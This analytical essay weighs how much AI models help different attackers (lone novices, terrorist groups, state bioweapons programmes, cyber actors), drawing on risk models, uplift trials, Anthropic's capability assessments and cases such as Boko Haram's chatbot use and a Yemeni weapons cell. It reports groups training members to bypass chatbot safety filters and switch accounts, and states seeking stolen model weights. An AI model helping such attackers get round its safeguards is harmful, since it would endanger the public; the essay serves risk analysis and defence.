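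Willingness and skill also increase each other's effect. Righetti found that raising only STEM graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness, to one per million, left them below 33,000. Raising both took the figure above 100,000. In the main scenario, the chance of an epidemic is 1.13%, but it would be 0.68% without the assumption that AI doubles novices' willingness.

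### What the reviewers thought

In March and April 2025, six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. They included Kathleen Vogel, a bioweapons scholar who has written sceptically about the threat, and Rocco Casagrande, owner of the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

| | Yearly chance before | Yearly chance after | Expected deaths before | Expected deaths after |
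|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Median of 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The similar medians only modestly support the model. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which probably drew their estimates towards the author's. Individual estimates also varied widely, and some people's 90% ranges did not overlap.

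The six experts, taken alone, expected AI to make less difference. Their median estimates rose from 75,000 to 350,000 for the number of people capable of an attack, less than fivefold, and only from 5,000 to 7,000 for expected deaths. One reviewer did not think AI would solve a lone attacker's technical problems, while another expected AI to have an even stronger effect than most people do.

The reviewers also disagreed about the assumptions that determine each group's share. Four thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become radicalised, and two argued the opposite. One rejected the assumption that people without STEM degrees are 30 times less willing than PhDs. Both groups of reviewers thought the chance of an attack becoming an epidemic depends on who makes the virus, whereas the model uses 20% for everyone.

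The number of deaths per epidemic may also differ between groups. One reviewer expected molecular biologists to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as STEM graduates. If an epidemic started by a PhD killed 100 times as many people as one started by a novice, PhDs would account for 96% of the expected deaths even after AI help, although novices would cause most of the epidemics.

### Limits of the estimate

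The model deliberately excludes states and groups with more than five people working on weapons, such as Aum Shinrikyo. A low estimate is therefore not evidence that AI would give little help to a well-funded organisation. The model also leaves out accidents and attacks with agents that do not spread from person to person.

Sorting people by education hides differences within each group. An insider who works with dangerous viruses and a biologist who has never handled one both count as PhDs with a 20% chance of success, even though AI would help the insider much less.

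*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes attempts to quantify AI risk as still at an early stage, and researchers disagree about how many of the values in the calculation to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses a similar calculation, multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm, but for biology it gives no values for the number of attacks or the harm. Omitting them avoids the weakest guesses, but without these values nobody can calculate which group of attackers poses more risk.

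Researchers also cannot assume that novices will gain the most from AI in other fields. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares nine models of cyberattacks and finds no consistent pattern in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more.

The AI scenario is an assumption. Righetti imagined a trial in which 100 STEM graduates had three months and $100,000 to make a virus from start to finish, and asked what a ten-point gain would mean. The Active Site trial found no such gain among novices using mid-2025 models.

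## Terrorist groups

A terrorist group can recruit a virologist, which gives it expertise that a lone novice lacks. It can also buy equipment, divide the work and carry on after one member leaves. But it has problems that an individual does not. Its leaders have to prefer a mass-casualty weapon to any other use of the same people and money. Its members have to keep the project secret for months or years, and someone has to manage scientists, suppliers and fighters who may know little about one another's work.

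Analysts who picture an organisation therefore tend to see motive, choice of weapon, secrecy and coordination as the bottlenecks, and a model's skill at virology can seem irrelevant. A hypothetical example shows how far they are right. Suppose a group has a 2% chance of deciding in a given year to build such a weapon. If it does, it has a 30% chance of staying hidden long enough, a 40% chance of holding the project together and a 20% chance of solving the scientific problems. Its overall chance of success is about 1 in 2,000. Perfect scientific help would raise that to about 1 in 400.

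The relative gain is fivefold, the same as if the group faced no other obstacle. The absolute gain is only about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 80 points for a group certain to clear the other obstacles. Someone who thinks scientific help hardly matters to terrorist groups is therefore judging the absolute gain, and that judgement depends on how often groups try and how many people a success would kill.

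### The preference for reliable weapons

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes most terrorist groups as technologically conservative. A new kind of bomb that fails to explode wastes time and money, embarrasses the group and may expose its members. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Even the attacks of September 11, 2001, combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism.

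Familiar weapons can also kill more people than exotic ones. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as the 2001 anthrax letters did.

Byman and Subrahmanian call terrorists "capable adopters" who take up tools once those tools are cheap and widespread, as the Islamic State did with social media. They expect AI to help mostly with propaganda, recruitment, fraud and everyday planning, and to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent. The CSIS brief also quotes other scholars who complain that warnings in this field often rest on imagined catastrophes rather than on what terrorists have done with AI. Planning for worst cases, such as attacks with hypothetical pathogens, also leaves officials less time to deal with the knives and vehicles that terrorists actually use.

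Terrorist groups' conservatism about weapons is good evidence of what they will do while unusual weapons remain unreliable. It is weaker evidence of what they will do in the future, because reliability depends partly on knowledge. If an AI model could make an unusual weapon reliable, caution would no longer rule it out.

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American policy institute, also expects terrorists to keep using guns and explosives, and finds that alarming. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, he compares similar attacks with very different death tolls. The Boston Marathon bombing killed five people and the Oklahoma City bombing 168. The San Bernardino shooting killed 14 and the 2015 Paris attacks 130. Brobst attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve.

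The second pair also shows how much an organisation contributes. A married couple carried out the San Bernardino attack, while the Islamic State sent several coordinated teams to Paris. AI might have helped the couple plan better, but it could not have supplied the additional gunmen that the Islamic State had.

### Secrecy and the size of a plot

Each additional member adds skill to a plot but also makes discovery more likely. Suppose each person has a 5% chance per year of exposing the plot, through carelessness, a change of heart or contact with an informer. Twenty people would have about a 5% chance of keeping the secret for three years, while ten would have about a 21% chance. An AI system that let ten people do the work of twenty would therefore more than quadruple the plot's chance of staying secret, even if it taught them no science.

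*AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from GovAI, distinguishes two effects AI could have on plotters. It could make them more skilled, or it could make them harder to detect, for instance by reducing their need to contact other people for support. A laboratory trial can measure only the gain in skill, but being harder to detect might matter more to a group that already has capable members.

AI also creates new risks of exposure. A group that relies on a commercial chatbot shares its questions with a company that can close its accounts and inform the authorities. The police also have AI tools. Byman and Subrahmanian add that advanced operations depend on trust, money and field experience, which a model does not supply.

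Anthropic's attack-planning trial with mixed teams for Claude Mythos 5 may be the closest thing to a test of a group. But the company assembled the teams and gave them a goal, so participants didn't have to find like-minded people, win over a sceptical leader or worry that a colleague might talk to the police.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State

Two groups dominate the discussion of what a terrorist organisation can achieve. One, Aum Shinrikyo, had tens of thousands of followers, whose donations gave it access to hundreds of millions of dollars. It recruited scientists and engineers from Japan's most promising graduates, and sought chemical and biological weapons. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people by the usual count. None of its biological attacks is known to have killed anyone.

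The Islamic State had fewer scientists but ruled territory. At its height it had about 30,000 fighters and could tax a population larger than New York City's. In 2015 it became the first terrorist group to produce a banned chemical agent and combine it with missiles, according to the European Leadership Network's *The potential terrorist use of large language models*. It carried out at least 76 chemical attacks in Syria and Iraq between 2014 and 2017, but they caused relatively few casualties because the group never managed to make the deadliest agents.

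Sceptics take these cases as proof that even able groups fail. Aum had money and scientists, and the Islamic State had money, land and time. If neither could cause mass deaths with such weapons, a smaller group with a chatbot would presumably do worse. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history of weapons programmes supports this reading, because it shows that secrecy, rivalry and poor management repeatedly caused trained staff to fail.

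The European Leadership Network draws the opposite lesson from the Islamic State. It attributes the programme's limits mainly to the fact that few members had the advanced technical knowledge that deadlier weapons require. On this account, the group had solved the organisational problems but lacked expertise, which a language model might provide.

Aum's record seems to count against that explanation, because Aum had scientists. But they may have lacked the right specialist knowledge. An organisation full of talented people from neighbouring fields resembles the skilled individuals who gained most from AI in Anthropic's planning tests. AI could have helped Aum a good deal if its staff failed because they lacked particular specialist knowledge, but much less if they failed because their leaders were impatient and their teams worked in isolation.

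Analysts cannot tell from the number of deaths which explanation is right. They would need to know where each project went wrong and whether better advice would have saved it. Without detailed records, they could misjudge the cause. In the Active Site trial, failures to assemble DNA looked like a lack of manual skill until researchers read the notebooks. Terrorist programmes seldom leave such complete records.

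There are also too few cases to establish that capable groups nearly always fail. Al-Qaeda, which invested in chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, is a third example. If three comparable groups try and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. These groups were not really comparable, so the estimate is even less certain than that.

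### Past exaggeration and the case for change

After September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists would soon use weapons of mass destruction, and this fear helped justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The weapons terrorists later made were crude. When al-Qaeda in Iraq added a toxic industrial chemical to its bombs in 2006 and 2007, the deaths generally came from the explosions rather than the gas.

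Someone who regards those fears as hype can still expect AI to increase the risk. On this view, terrorists failed because the technical barriers were high, and AI and synthetic biology are now lowering them. Militant groups also attract educated people. More than half of the 79 jihadists behind five major attacks between 1993 and 2005 had attended university. The current warnings also come from the people who build the technology, whereas those in 2003 came from politicians.

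The last point carries the least weight. The head of an AI company may know what a model can do, but has no special knowledge of whether a militant group wants a biological weapon or could run a laboratory. The education figures also need careful reading, because the most common subject among the graduates was engineering. An engineer who joins a militant group can probably build a better bomb, but would start close to a novice in virology. The case for change therefore rests on the claim that technical barriers were decisive, and the evidence for that from Aum and the Islamic State is unclear.

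### Which groups want mass deaths

Mauroni, who writes about policy on weapons of mass destruction, thinks the argument skips the question of which existing terrorist group aims to cause mass deaths with a novel biological weapon, and he challenges readers to name one. He also doubts that AI would remove the main technical obstacles. He cites five requirements that the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg published in 2005, and accepts that an unrestricted model could help with the three that concern handling and production. But he thinks it would not overcome the difficulty of obtaining the right material, which is the first requirement, or of delivering it effectively, which is the last.

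Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, takes nearly the opposite view of motive, arguing that lack of capability has historically limited mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation. The two views may partly concern different kinds of attack. Many extremists have wanted to kill dozens or hundreds of people, and some have bungled the attempt, but this does not show that as many want to start an epidemic, which they could not aim or stop.

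Byman and Subrahmanian argue that an established group might forgo a weapon it could build because most groups use violence for political ends. Even the Islamic State had constituents it would not want to harm in large numbers. According to the CSIS brief, the greater danger comes from cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death or social collapse for its own sake. The FBI now uses the label "nihilistic violent extremists" for people driven mainly by hatred of society.

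The motive to cause a pandemic and the organisation to carry it out tend not to occur together. Groups with thousands of members and a steady income usually have supporters to protect and aims that a pandemic would wreck, while people with nothing to protect are often alone. Aum is prominent in the debate because it had both apocalyptic beliefs and a large budget. Estimates of the risk from terrorist groups depend heavily on how often groups like Aum are expected to appear.

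Mauroni's challenge is useful because it forces analysts to say whom they fear. But it offers limited reassurance because it concerns only existing groups known to have such aims. Few people outside Japan would have named Aum in 1993. A new group could form, or an existing one could split and stop caring about its constituents. AI could also shorten the time between a group's decision to seek such a weapon and its first attack, leaving intelligence agencies less time to notice.

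Mauroni was replying in part to *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026). Hersman and Nelson object to testing focused on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" as much for the choice of weapon as for the number of people. Making a chemical weapon or an improvised explosive involves different technical steps from making a virus, so a model's results on virology tests are little evidence of whether it would help with the others. Hersman and Nelson want separate tests for each, and closer cooperation between companies and governments, which hold the classified intelligence about real groups.

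They also think smaller attacks can give warning of larger ones, because someone who explores a chemical or explosive attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one. Mauroni's account of motive suggests otherwise, since a group that succeeds with explosives has less reason to change. Who is right probably depends on the group, and there are too few historical cases to settle the question.

Mauroni welcomes their attention to more likely threats but doubts that the partnerships will ever exist. He would rather have intelligence agencies act against the groups than have regulators write rules for AI systems. Naming the attacker resolves little of this disagreement; both sides are discussing terrorist groups, yet they still differ on how many want such weapons and at what point to stop them.

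### AI use in Boko Haram

Until 2026, most public evidence about terrorists' use of AI came from the propaganda they posted online. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy instead interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, an active jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria with two rival factions. She held 57 face-to-face interviews and published her findings in July. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes the findings in detail.

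Interviewees said both factions used commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Before operations, members asked the chatbots about captured military equipment, faulty weapons and explosive devices. Afterwards, they asked what had gone wrong. One former fighter described losing 60 of the 200 men sent on an attack, and said the group had learned from AI that sending 20 was sometimes enough.

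Both factions had set up specialist units that managed accounts and subscriptions, asked the models questions and turned the answers into advice for commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and passed their questions up the chain of command. Foreign operatives linked to the Islamic State ran training sessions between 2023 and 2025, and about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one of them. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the Islamic State has offered training in prompting and bypassing safety filters since 2023.

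A group organised in this way differs from the solitary user assumed in most uplift studies. A Boko Haram commander could ask a more experienced colleague how to use a model, which novices in the Active Site trial could not do. When a model refused a request, members could seek help from trainers or switch accounts. A safety test that ends when one user gives up will underestimate what such a group can obtain.

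The interviews are much weaker evidence of how large the uplift was. Juelich did not measure it, and did not claim that AI had enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The accounts are former members' recollections. Several described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks, but without a baseline, nobody knows how much of the improvement would have happened without AI. Commanders might, for example, have learned to send smaller units from their own losses, or from the foreign operatives who were training them.

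Press accounts give different dates for the interviews, which affects how current the evidence is. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places them mostly in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. The earlier dates are probably the years the interviewees described. Either way, much of what they reported involved models far weaker than those available now.

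Boko Haram's use of AI has stayed conventional. Some former members expressed openness to mass-casualty weapons, which answers a small part of Mauroni's challenge, but openness among people who have left is much weaker evidence than a programme funded by the leaders. The group's experience with raids and bombs may not carry over to biology. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter told Juelich. But a group that mounts many raids can still see within a day whether the AI's advice worked, and then ask again. Someone developing a biological weapon gets slower and more ambiguous results, and has far fewer chances to correct a model's mistakes.

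The findings fit Byman and Subrahmanian's description of capable adopters fairly well. The factions took a cheap, widely available product and used it to do familiar things better. The cautious view had not led people to expect that they would build an organisation around it so quickly. One can therefore doubt that terrorists want biological weapons and still be concerned about how they already use AI. The CSIS brief cites press reports of an Indian charge sheet alleging that a man linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch consulted both YouTube and ChatGPT before a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. That case also lacks a baseline, since nobody can say whether YouTube alone would have been enough.

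### The weapons cell in Yemen

When Anthropic prepared *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), its investigators could read some of what the attackers had typed. One case concerns a cell in northern Yemen with three weapons programmes, one for a guided rocket and two for longer-range missiles. Its members used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies of the model at once and gave each a role, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

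Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed, because within hours the members were asking Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that they had put a working weapon into service. It banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation software that it could run without Claude.

This is better evidence of uplift than the Boko Haram interviews, because it identifies a job that AI took over. A small group that lacks software engineers has to recruit them, pay them and trust them. The cell assigned that work to a model, which eased a shortage of skilled labour and perhaps also made it easier to keep the work secret. The time saved is unknown. The investigators saw only part of the programme, and they don't know what the group would have managed with freely available software and a few more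 recruits.

Anthropic's companion study, *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), supports the idea that AI can replace scarce specialists. On some military and intelligence tasks, models did work that only a few highly trained experts could do before. However, these tests measured the models' abilities, and a group still needs hardware and people who know how to use it.

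Anthropic says that the members of the Yemen cell, like the people in similar cases, were already familiar with the hardware and had access to it. The cell used AI for software, where it is strongest, and still seems to have failed when it launched a real rocket. A group trying to make a biological weapon would need AI to help with much more than software. The case suggests that AI can fill a gap in an existing weapons programme, but it is not evidence that AI can create a new one.

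It is also unclear whether the cell belongs in this category. Anthropic does not name the group behind it, but Elgan (2026), in *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*, writes that the cell was "Houthis, obviously". The guess is reasonable, since the Houthis control most of northern Yemen. But they govern that territory, run armed forces and receive support from Iran, so if he is right, the case is better evidence about something close to a state programme than about an ordinary terrorist group.

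Elgan's headline is further from the evidence. The five biology cases Anthropic describes involved working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm. The weapons in the Yemen case were conventional. A reader who combined the biology cases with the Yemen case would conclude that terrorists had been caught making biological weapons with Claude, which none of the cases shows.

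### Predicting the first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) shifts the focus from attackers' goals to how particular mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. Juelich co-wrote the paper, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

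Predictions of this kind can help settle the dispute over terrorist groups only if they specify the attacker. A biological attack by an established group with a political programme would count heavily against the view that constituents and caution restrain such groups. An attack by a new apocalyptic cult would fit Byman and Subrahmanian's exception and show that Mauroni's question about existing groups was too narrow. If the first major attack came from one person with no organisation, it would provide very little evidence about terrorist groups.

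## State weapons programmes

A government can work on a biological weapon without hiding from its own police, and it can hire specialists, build laboratories and pay for years of failed experiments. A lack of hands-on skill, money and equipment stops most novices and hinders most terrorist groups, but it is a much smaller problem for a state. A state is more likely to be held back by the limits of existing science, the time the work takes and the need to hide it from foreign intelligence services. Before any of these matter, its leaders have to decide that they want such a weapon.

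AI can help a state weapons programme directly with the science and the speed. Its effects on secrecy and on the decision to seek a weapon are indirect. A programme that needs fewer people and less time is easier to hide, and a cheaper weapon may tempt governments that would not otherwise have pursued one.

### A high baseline and high stakes

Some experts conclude that AI adds little to the danger from states, because state scientists already know most of what a model could tell them and because fear of retaliation keeps governments from using the weapons they build. Others think a small improvement to a strong programme could do more harm than a large improvement to a novice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* supports the second view, saying that states would probably gain less in relative terms but suggesting that even modest help could matter more in absolute terms when a programme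 can combine it with specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories. The review argues this without citing any measurement of a state's uplift.

A hypothetical comparison shows how the two views differ. Suppose AI raises a strong state programme's chance of developing an exceptionally destructive weapon from 50% to 55%. If the weapon, once developed, has a 1% chance of being released, and a release would kill ten million people, AI adds 5,000 expected deaths. Suppose AI also raises each of 1,000 novices' chances of a successful attack from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and each successful attack would kill 10,000 people. That adds 900 expected deaths. The state programme accounts for more than five times as much of the added harm, although AI made it only 1.1 times as likely to succeed and made each novice ten times as likely.

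If fear of retaliation cut the chance of release to 0.1%, the programme would add only 500 deaths and the novices would be the greater concern. At 0.18%, the two would be of equal concern. A high baseline therefore does not justify the first view by itself, since it limits the relative gain but not the harm. The first view depends mostly on deterrence, which no test of an AI model can measure.

Deterrence also works only on people who choose to release a weapon. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. In the forum essay on catastrophic biological risk, most of the expected danger from states comes from accidental or unauthorised release. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the 2001 anthrax letters, that anthrax also came from a government laboratory, although one that worked on defence. An AI system that let a programme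 run more experiments could increase these risks even if the government never meant to use the results.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the danger into similar steps. A well-resourced programme would have to attempt a weapon more dangerous than any before it, succeed, and then release it deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. It still treats the threat as a priority because the damage could far exceed that of COVID-19.

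### Rich and poor programmes

States differ from one another almost as much as they differ from terrorist groups. In *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology*, LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues (2024) worked through seven scenarios for the US intelligence community, with attackers ranging from an untrained "dabbler" to a state. They expected chatbots to do little for an advanced state, because its scientists would already know the literature and could ask a colleague about anything outside their field. A state with weaker research institutions might gain more, because its staff would have less experience and might struggle with papers in English.

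The reasoning still applies, although the chatbots of early 2024 are obsolete. A novice cannot act on most expert advice, and the richest programmes can hire the experts. Good advice helps most when a government has working laboratories but lacks particular specialists, so among states, the relative gain may be largest for programmes of middling capability. The richest programmes could still account for more of the added harm, because they are the most likely to finish an exceptionally dangerous weapon.

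### Design tools and automated laboratories

Experts who picture a state as the attacker usually worry more about biological design tools than about chatbots. LaLonde and colleagues thought these tools were probably beyond terrorist groups. Computational biologists at LaLonde's research organisation, MITRE, needed up to 80 hours to install some of them. LaLonde and colleagues expected the tools to shorten an advanced state's projects more than to make impossible ones possible, perhaps saving years if the aim was an organism unlike anything in nature.

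The saving comes from the repeated rounds of such research, in which scientists design something, build it, test it and use the result to improve the next design. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds, each with two months of design and four months of building and testing. The project would take ten years.

| Help available | Effect on the project | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 rounds of six months | 10 years |
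| Chatbot | Halves design time | 8.3 years |
| Automated laboratory | Halves building and testing time | 6.7 years |
| Design tool | Halves the number of rounds | 5 years |
| Design tool and automated laboratory | 10 rounds of four months | 3.3 years |

The figures are invented, but they show why someone thinking about a state might dismiss a chatbot and take the other two seriously. A novice who cannot complete the first round does not benefit from a reduction in the number of rounds needed.

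Existing tools have not gone this far with dangerous organisms. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, researchers have used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that proved viable in the laboratory. The review also describes systems that design proteins, build and test them automatically, and learn from the results. Montague's objection applies here too, because a robot can measure how well a protein binds but not how a disease would spread through a population. If assessing spread is the slowest part of the work, faster laboratory rounds would save a programme much less time than the table suggests.

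LaLonde and colleagues predicted that language models would become a "force multiplier" for states once the models could operate design tools and automated laboratories on their own. General AI agents can now do some of this work, so an expert who had good reason to dismiss chatbots in 2024 would need to reassess that judgment. Weaker programmes may benefit most, since an agent that installs the software and explains its output does work for which rich programmes already employ staff.

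### What held past programmes back

According to Righetti's historical figures, the Soviet Union spent more than 400 times as much on its biological programme as Iraq did. Iraq spent only a third more on its programme than Aum Shinrikyo spent on biological and chemical weapons combined.

By 1991 Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, while Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed. Money explains little of that difference. Iraq's scientists worked in state facilities under government protection, and could run a large production site without fear of a police raid. An AI model that gave Aum the same technical knowledge would not have given it those facilities or that protection.

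Lack of knowledge limited the quality of what states produced. Iraq's weapons were crude, and Soviet biologists started well behind in genetics because their government had suppressed the field until the mid-1960s. Bad management, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history stresses, was also a problem. AI could plausibly have helped with the lack of knowledge. It might have eased the effects of bad management by giving isolated scientists something to consult, but it could not have made their superiors share results.

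Most of the other outcomes depended on politics. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its programme in secret after signing the 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons, but there is no confirmed case of it using them in war. Iraq accelerated its work during the war with Iran but did not use the weapons in 1991, and historians still argue about how far American threats explain that restraint. Military defeat and international inspections then ended Iraq's programme. South Africa's programme concentrated on poisons for use against individual opponents and ended with apartheid.

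Lack of scientific knowledge alone did not stop any of the three governments from getting a weapon it badly wanted. This favours the view that leaders' decisions matter more than information. But the Soviet and Iraqi programmes show that governments will sometimes spend heavily on weapons they have promised not to build, and better knowledge would have made those weapons more dangerous. Three programmes are too few to establish how often deterrence works, particularly when the most successful secret programmes may never have been discovered.

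### Claude Opus 4.6 and its successors

Anthropic's safety policy once included a capability threshold for models that could substantially uplift "moderately-resourced state programs". A model could reach it by helping to design new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or sharply lowering technical barriers. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but said that the judgement was less clear than it would have liked.

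The main evidence against a large uplift came from trials with people. In one, biologists who used the model to plan unfamiliar research scored about twice as high as those without it, but graders did not broadly regard any plan as highly creative or likely to succeed. Specialists found that the model summarised literature well and produced ideas quickly, but presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence.

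Anthropic was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme build a weapon, for two reasons. First, the model scored too highly on automated tests for the results to rule out the relevant abilities. On one set of creative biology questions, it scored 0.60, compared with 0.14 for people with doctorates. Second, Anthropic acknowledged that it had a limited understanding of the attackers, partly because it could not see restricted information. It did not know which obstacles hold such a programme back, so it could not tell whether the model would help overcome them.

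Later assessments reached the same formal verdict, but the definition of the threshold changed.

| Model | What would cross the threshold | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes | Not crossed, with substantial uncertainty |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Replacing the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon | Not crossed, but much less clearly than before |
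| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | The same | Not crossed |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. That might well have crossed the threshold as worded in February, which counted substantial acceleration. It did not cross the threshold as reworded in June, because the model could not stand in for most world-class specialists. A team that already employs such specialists can gain a great deal from AI without replacing any of them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the replacement of experts as a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that route.

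The reasons for clearing Mythos 5.1 also apply better to some attackers than to others. Anthropic cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration and mistakes that take considerable expertise to notice. Those mistakes would defeat a novice, but they are mostly a nuisance to a state programme, which has people who can notice them. The weak ideas and poor judgement are more reassuring about a state programme, because they limit what the model can contribute to a team that already has everything else.

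The tests also do not reflect the resources a state would have. In an automated exercise on designing genetic sequences, Mythos 5.1 had two hours and a computing allowance that MCNAIR priced at about $50. MCNAIR estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the resources. A government could spend thousands of times more and continue for years. MCNAIR agreed with Anthropic's verdict on the public evidence, but objected that no outside body had checked the chemical and biological assessment before release.

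### Safeguards for different attackers

Filters on chatbots, checks on DNA orders and controls on materials deny an attacker something hard to replace. A novice turned away by a supplier may have nowhere else to go, but a government can often produce what it needs in its own laboratories. It can also use software that is already public. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a survey of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries, in which 61.5% of the tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

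AI companies have mostly designed their defences against weaker attackers. In a September account quoted by the American radio station WDBO, Anthropic said the safeguards on its 2025 models aimed mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons. The company had considered those models far too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but said it was no longer certain of this for its current models. Even the basic defences had gaps, as about 50,000 contractors had access to models without the biological filters between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Many of the firms that vetted these contractors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers described in Anthropic's policy, so they were unlikely to stop a government.

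Extending the filters to sophisticated users can also block ordinary scientists, who ask similar questions. In February, Anthropic doubted whether blocking everything useful to an advanced programme would be worth the loss to medicine and biology. By June it had restricted advanced biology in the public version of Mythos 5 and planned to give vetted researchers fuller access.

A government also has a reason to avoid a foreign company's chatbot, since asking it questions could expose a secret programme. The government would be safer using a model it had trained, downloaded or stolen. Anthropic thought a highly capable state making a determined effort would have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model's weights, the files that contain what it has learned, but did not believe states were making this a priority.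 A state could also try to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, and Anthropic reported disrupting one covert campaign to do this with a newer model. Protecting the weights is therefore the AI company's most important defence against a state, whereas a novice could do little with them.

Even perfect security would leave states with their own scientists and models, so other governments have to persuade them not to build or use such weapons. That requires intelligence about secret programmes, the ability to trace an attack and a believable threat to respond. The treaty bans weapons according to their purpose, so it covers any that a government develops with AI, but it does not provide for routine inspections. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable thought scientists and other experts could still agree on norms in informal meetings when relations between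 governments were poor.

They also recommended preparing for attacks that prevention fails to stop. Disease surveillance and emergency planning can reduce the harm from a novice, a state or an accident, so these measures do not depend on guessing the attacker correctly. Both are difficult to do well. In the American BioWatch system, for example, harmless natural microbes repeatedly set off the alarms.

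Restrictions on AI can still slow some states. A poorly funded programme that depends on a commercial model may lack the means to steal it or build a substitute, and each query gives the company a chance to detect the programme. A well-funded programme has more alternatives, but its government is also more likely to have cities, armies and trade that others can threaten in retaliation.

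## Cyberattacks, where assessments are made attacker by attacker

Estimates of how much AI would help a biological attacker rely mostly on trials and guesswork, because there have been few attacks to study. Cyberattacks happen every day, and investigators can often tell roughly who was behind them. Officials have therefore published forecasts that name the attacker, and enough time has passed to compare them with what happened.

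### The 2024 forecast

In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which rated how much AI would help three classes of attacker over the next two years. The ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

| Activity | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
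|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant (from a low base) |
| Making malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate (from a low base) |
| Moving through a network after breaking in | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Extracting data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Hacktivists are hackers with a political cause, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software.

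The least skilled attackers have the highest uplift rating for research and deception. The NCSC expected chatbots to remove the spelling, grammar and translation mistakes that often expose fraudulent emails. A state that already employs fluent writers has fewer of these mistakes to remove. All three classes have the same rating for extracting data, because AI can quickly summarise large numbers of files and identify the valuable ones for any attacker who has gained access to them.

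The ratings for malware and exploits are harder to interpret. The NCSC thought AI could produce malware that escapes detection only if someone trained it on good examples. It saw a "realistic possibility", which in British intelligence assessments means a chance of roughly 40% to 50%, that highly capable states had large enough collections to do so. It rated the uplift to organised criminals as minimal and the uplift to novices as moderate, yet the accompanying text says that any limited uplift in this area would probably go only to attackers who were already capable. The most likely explanation is that the ratings refer to different products, since a novice who could write no malware at all gains a lot from a simple program that a professional would not bother with.

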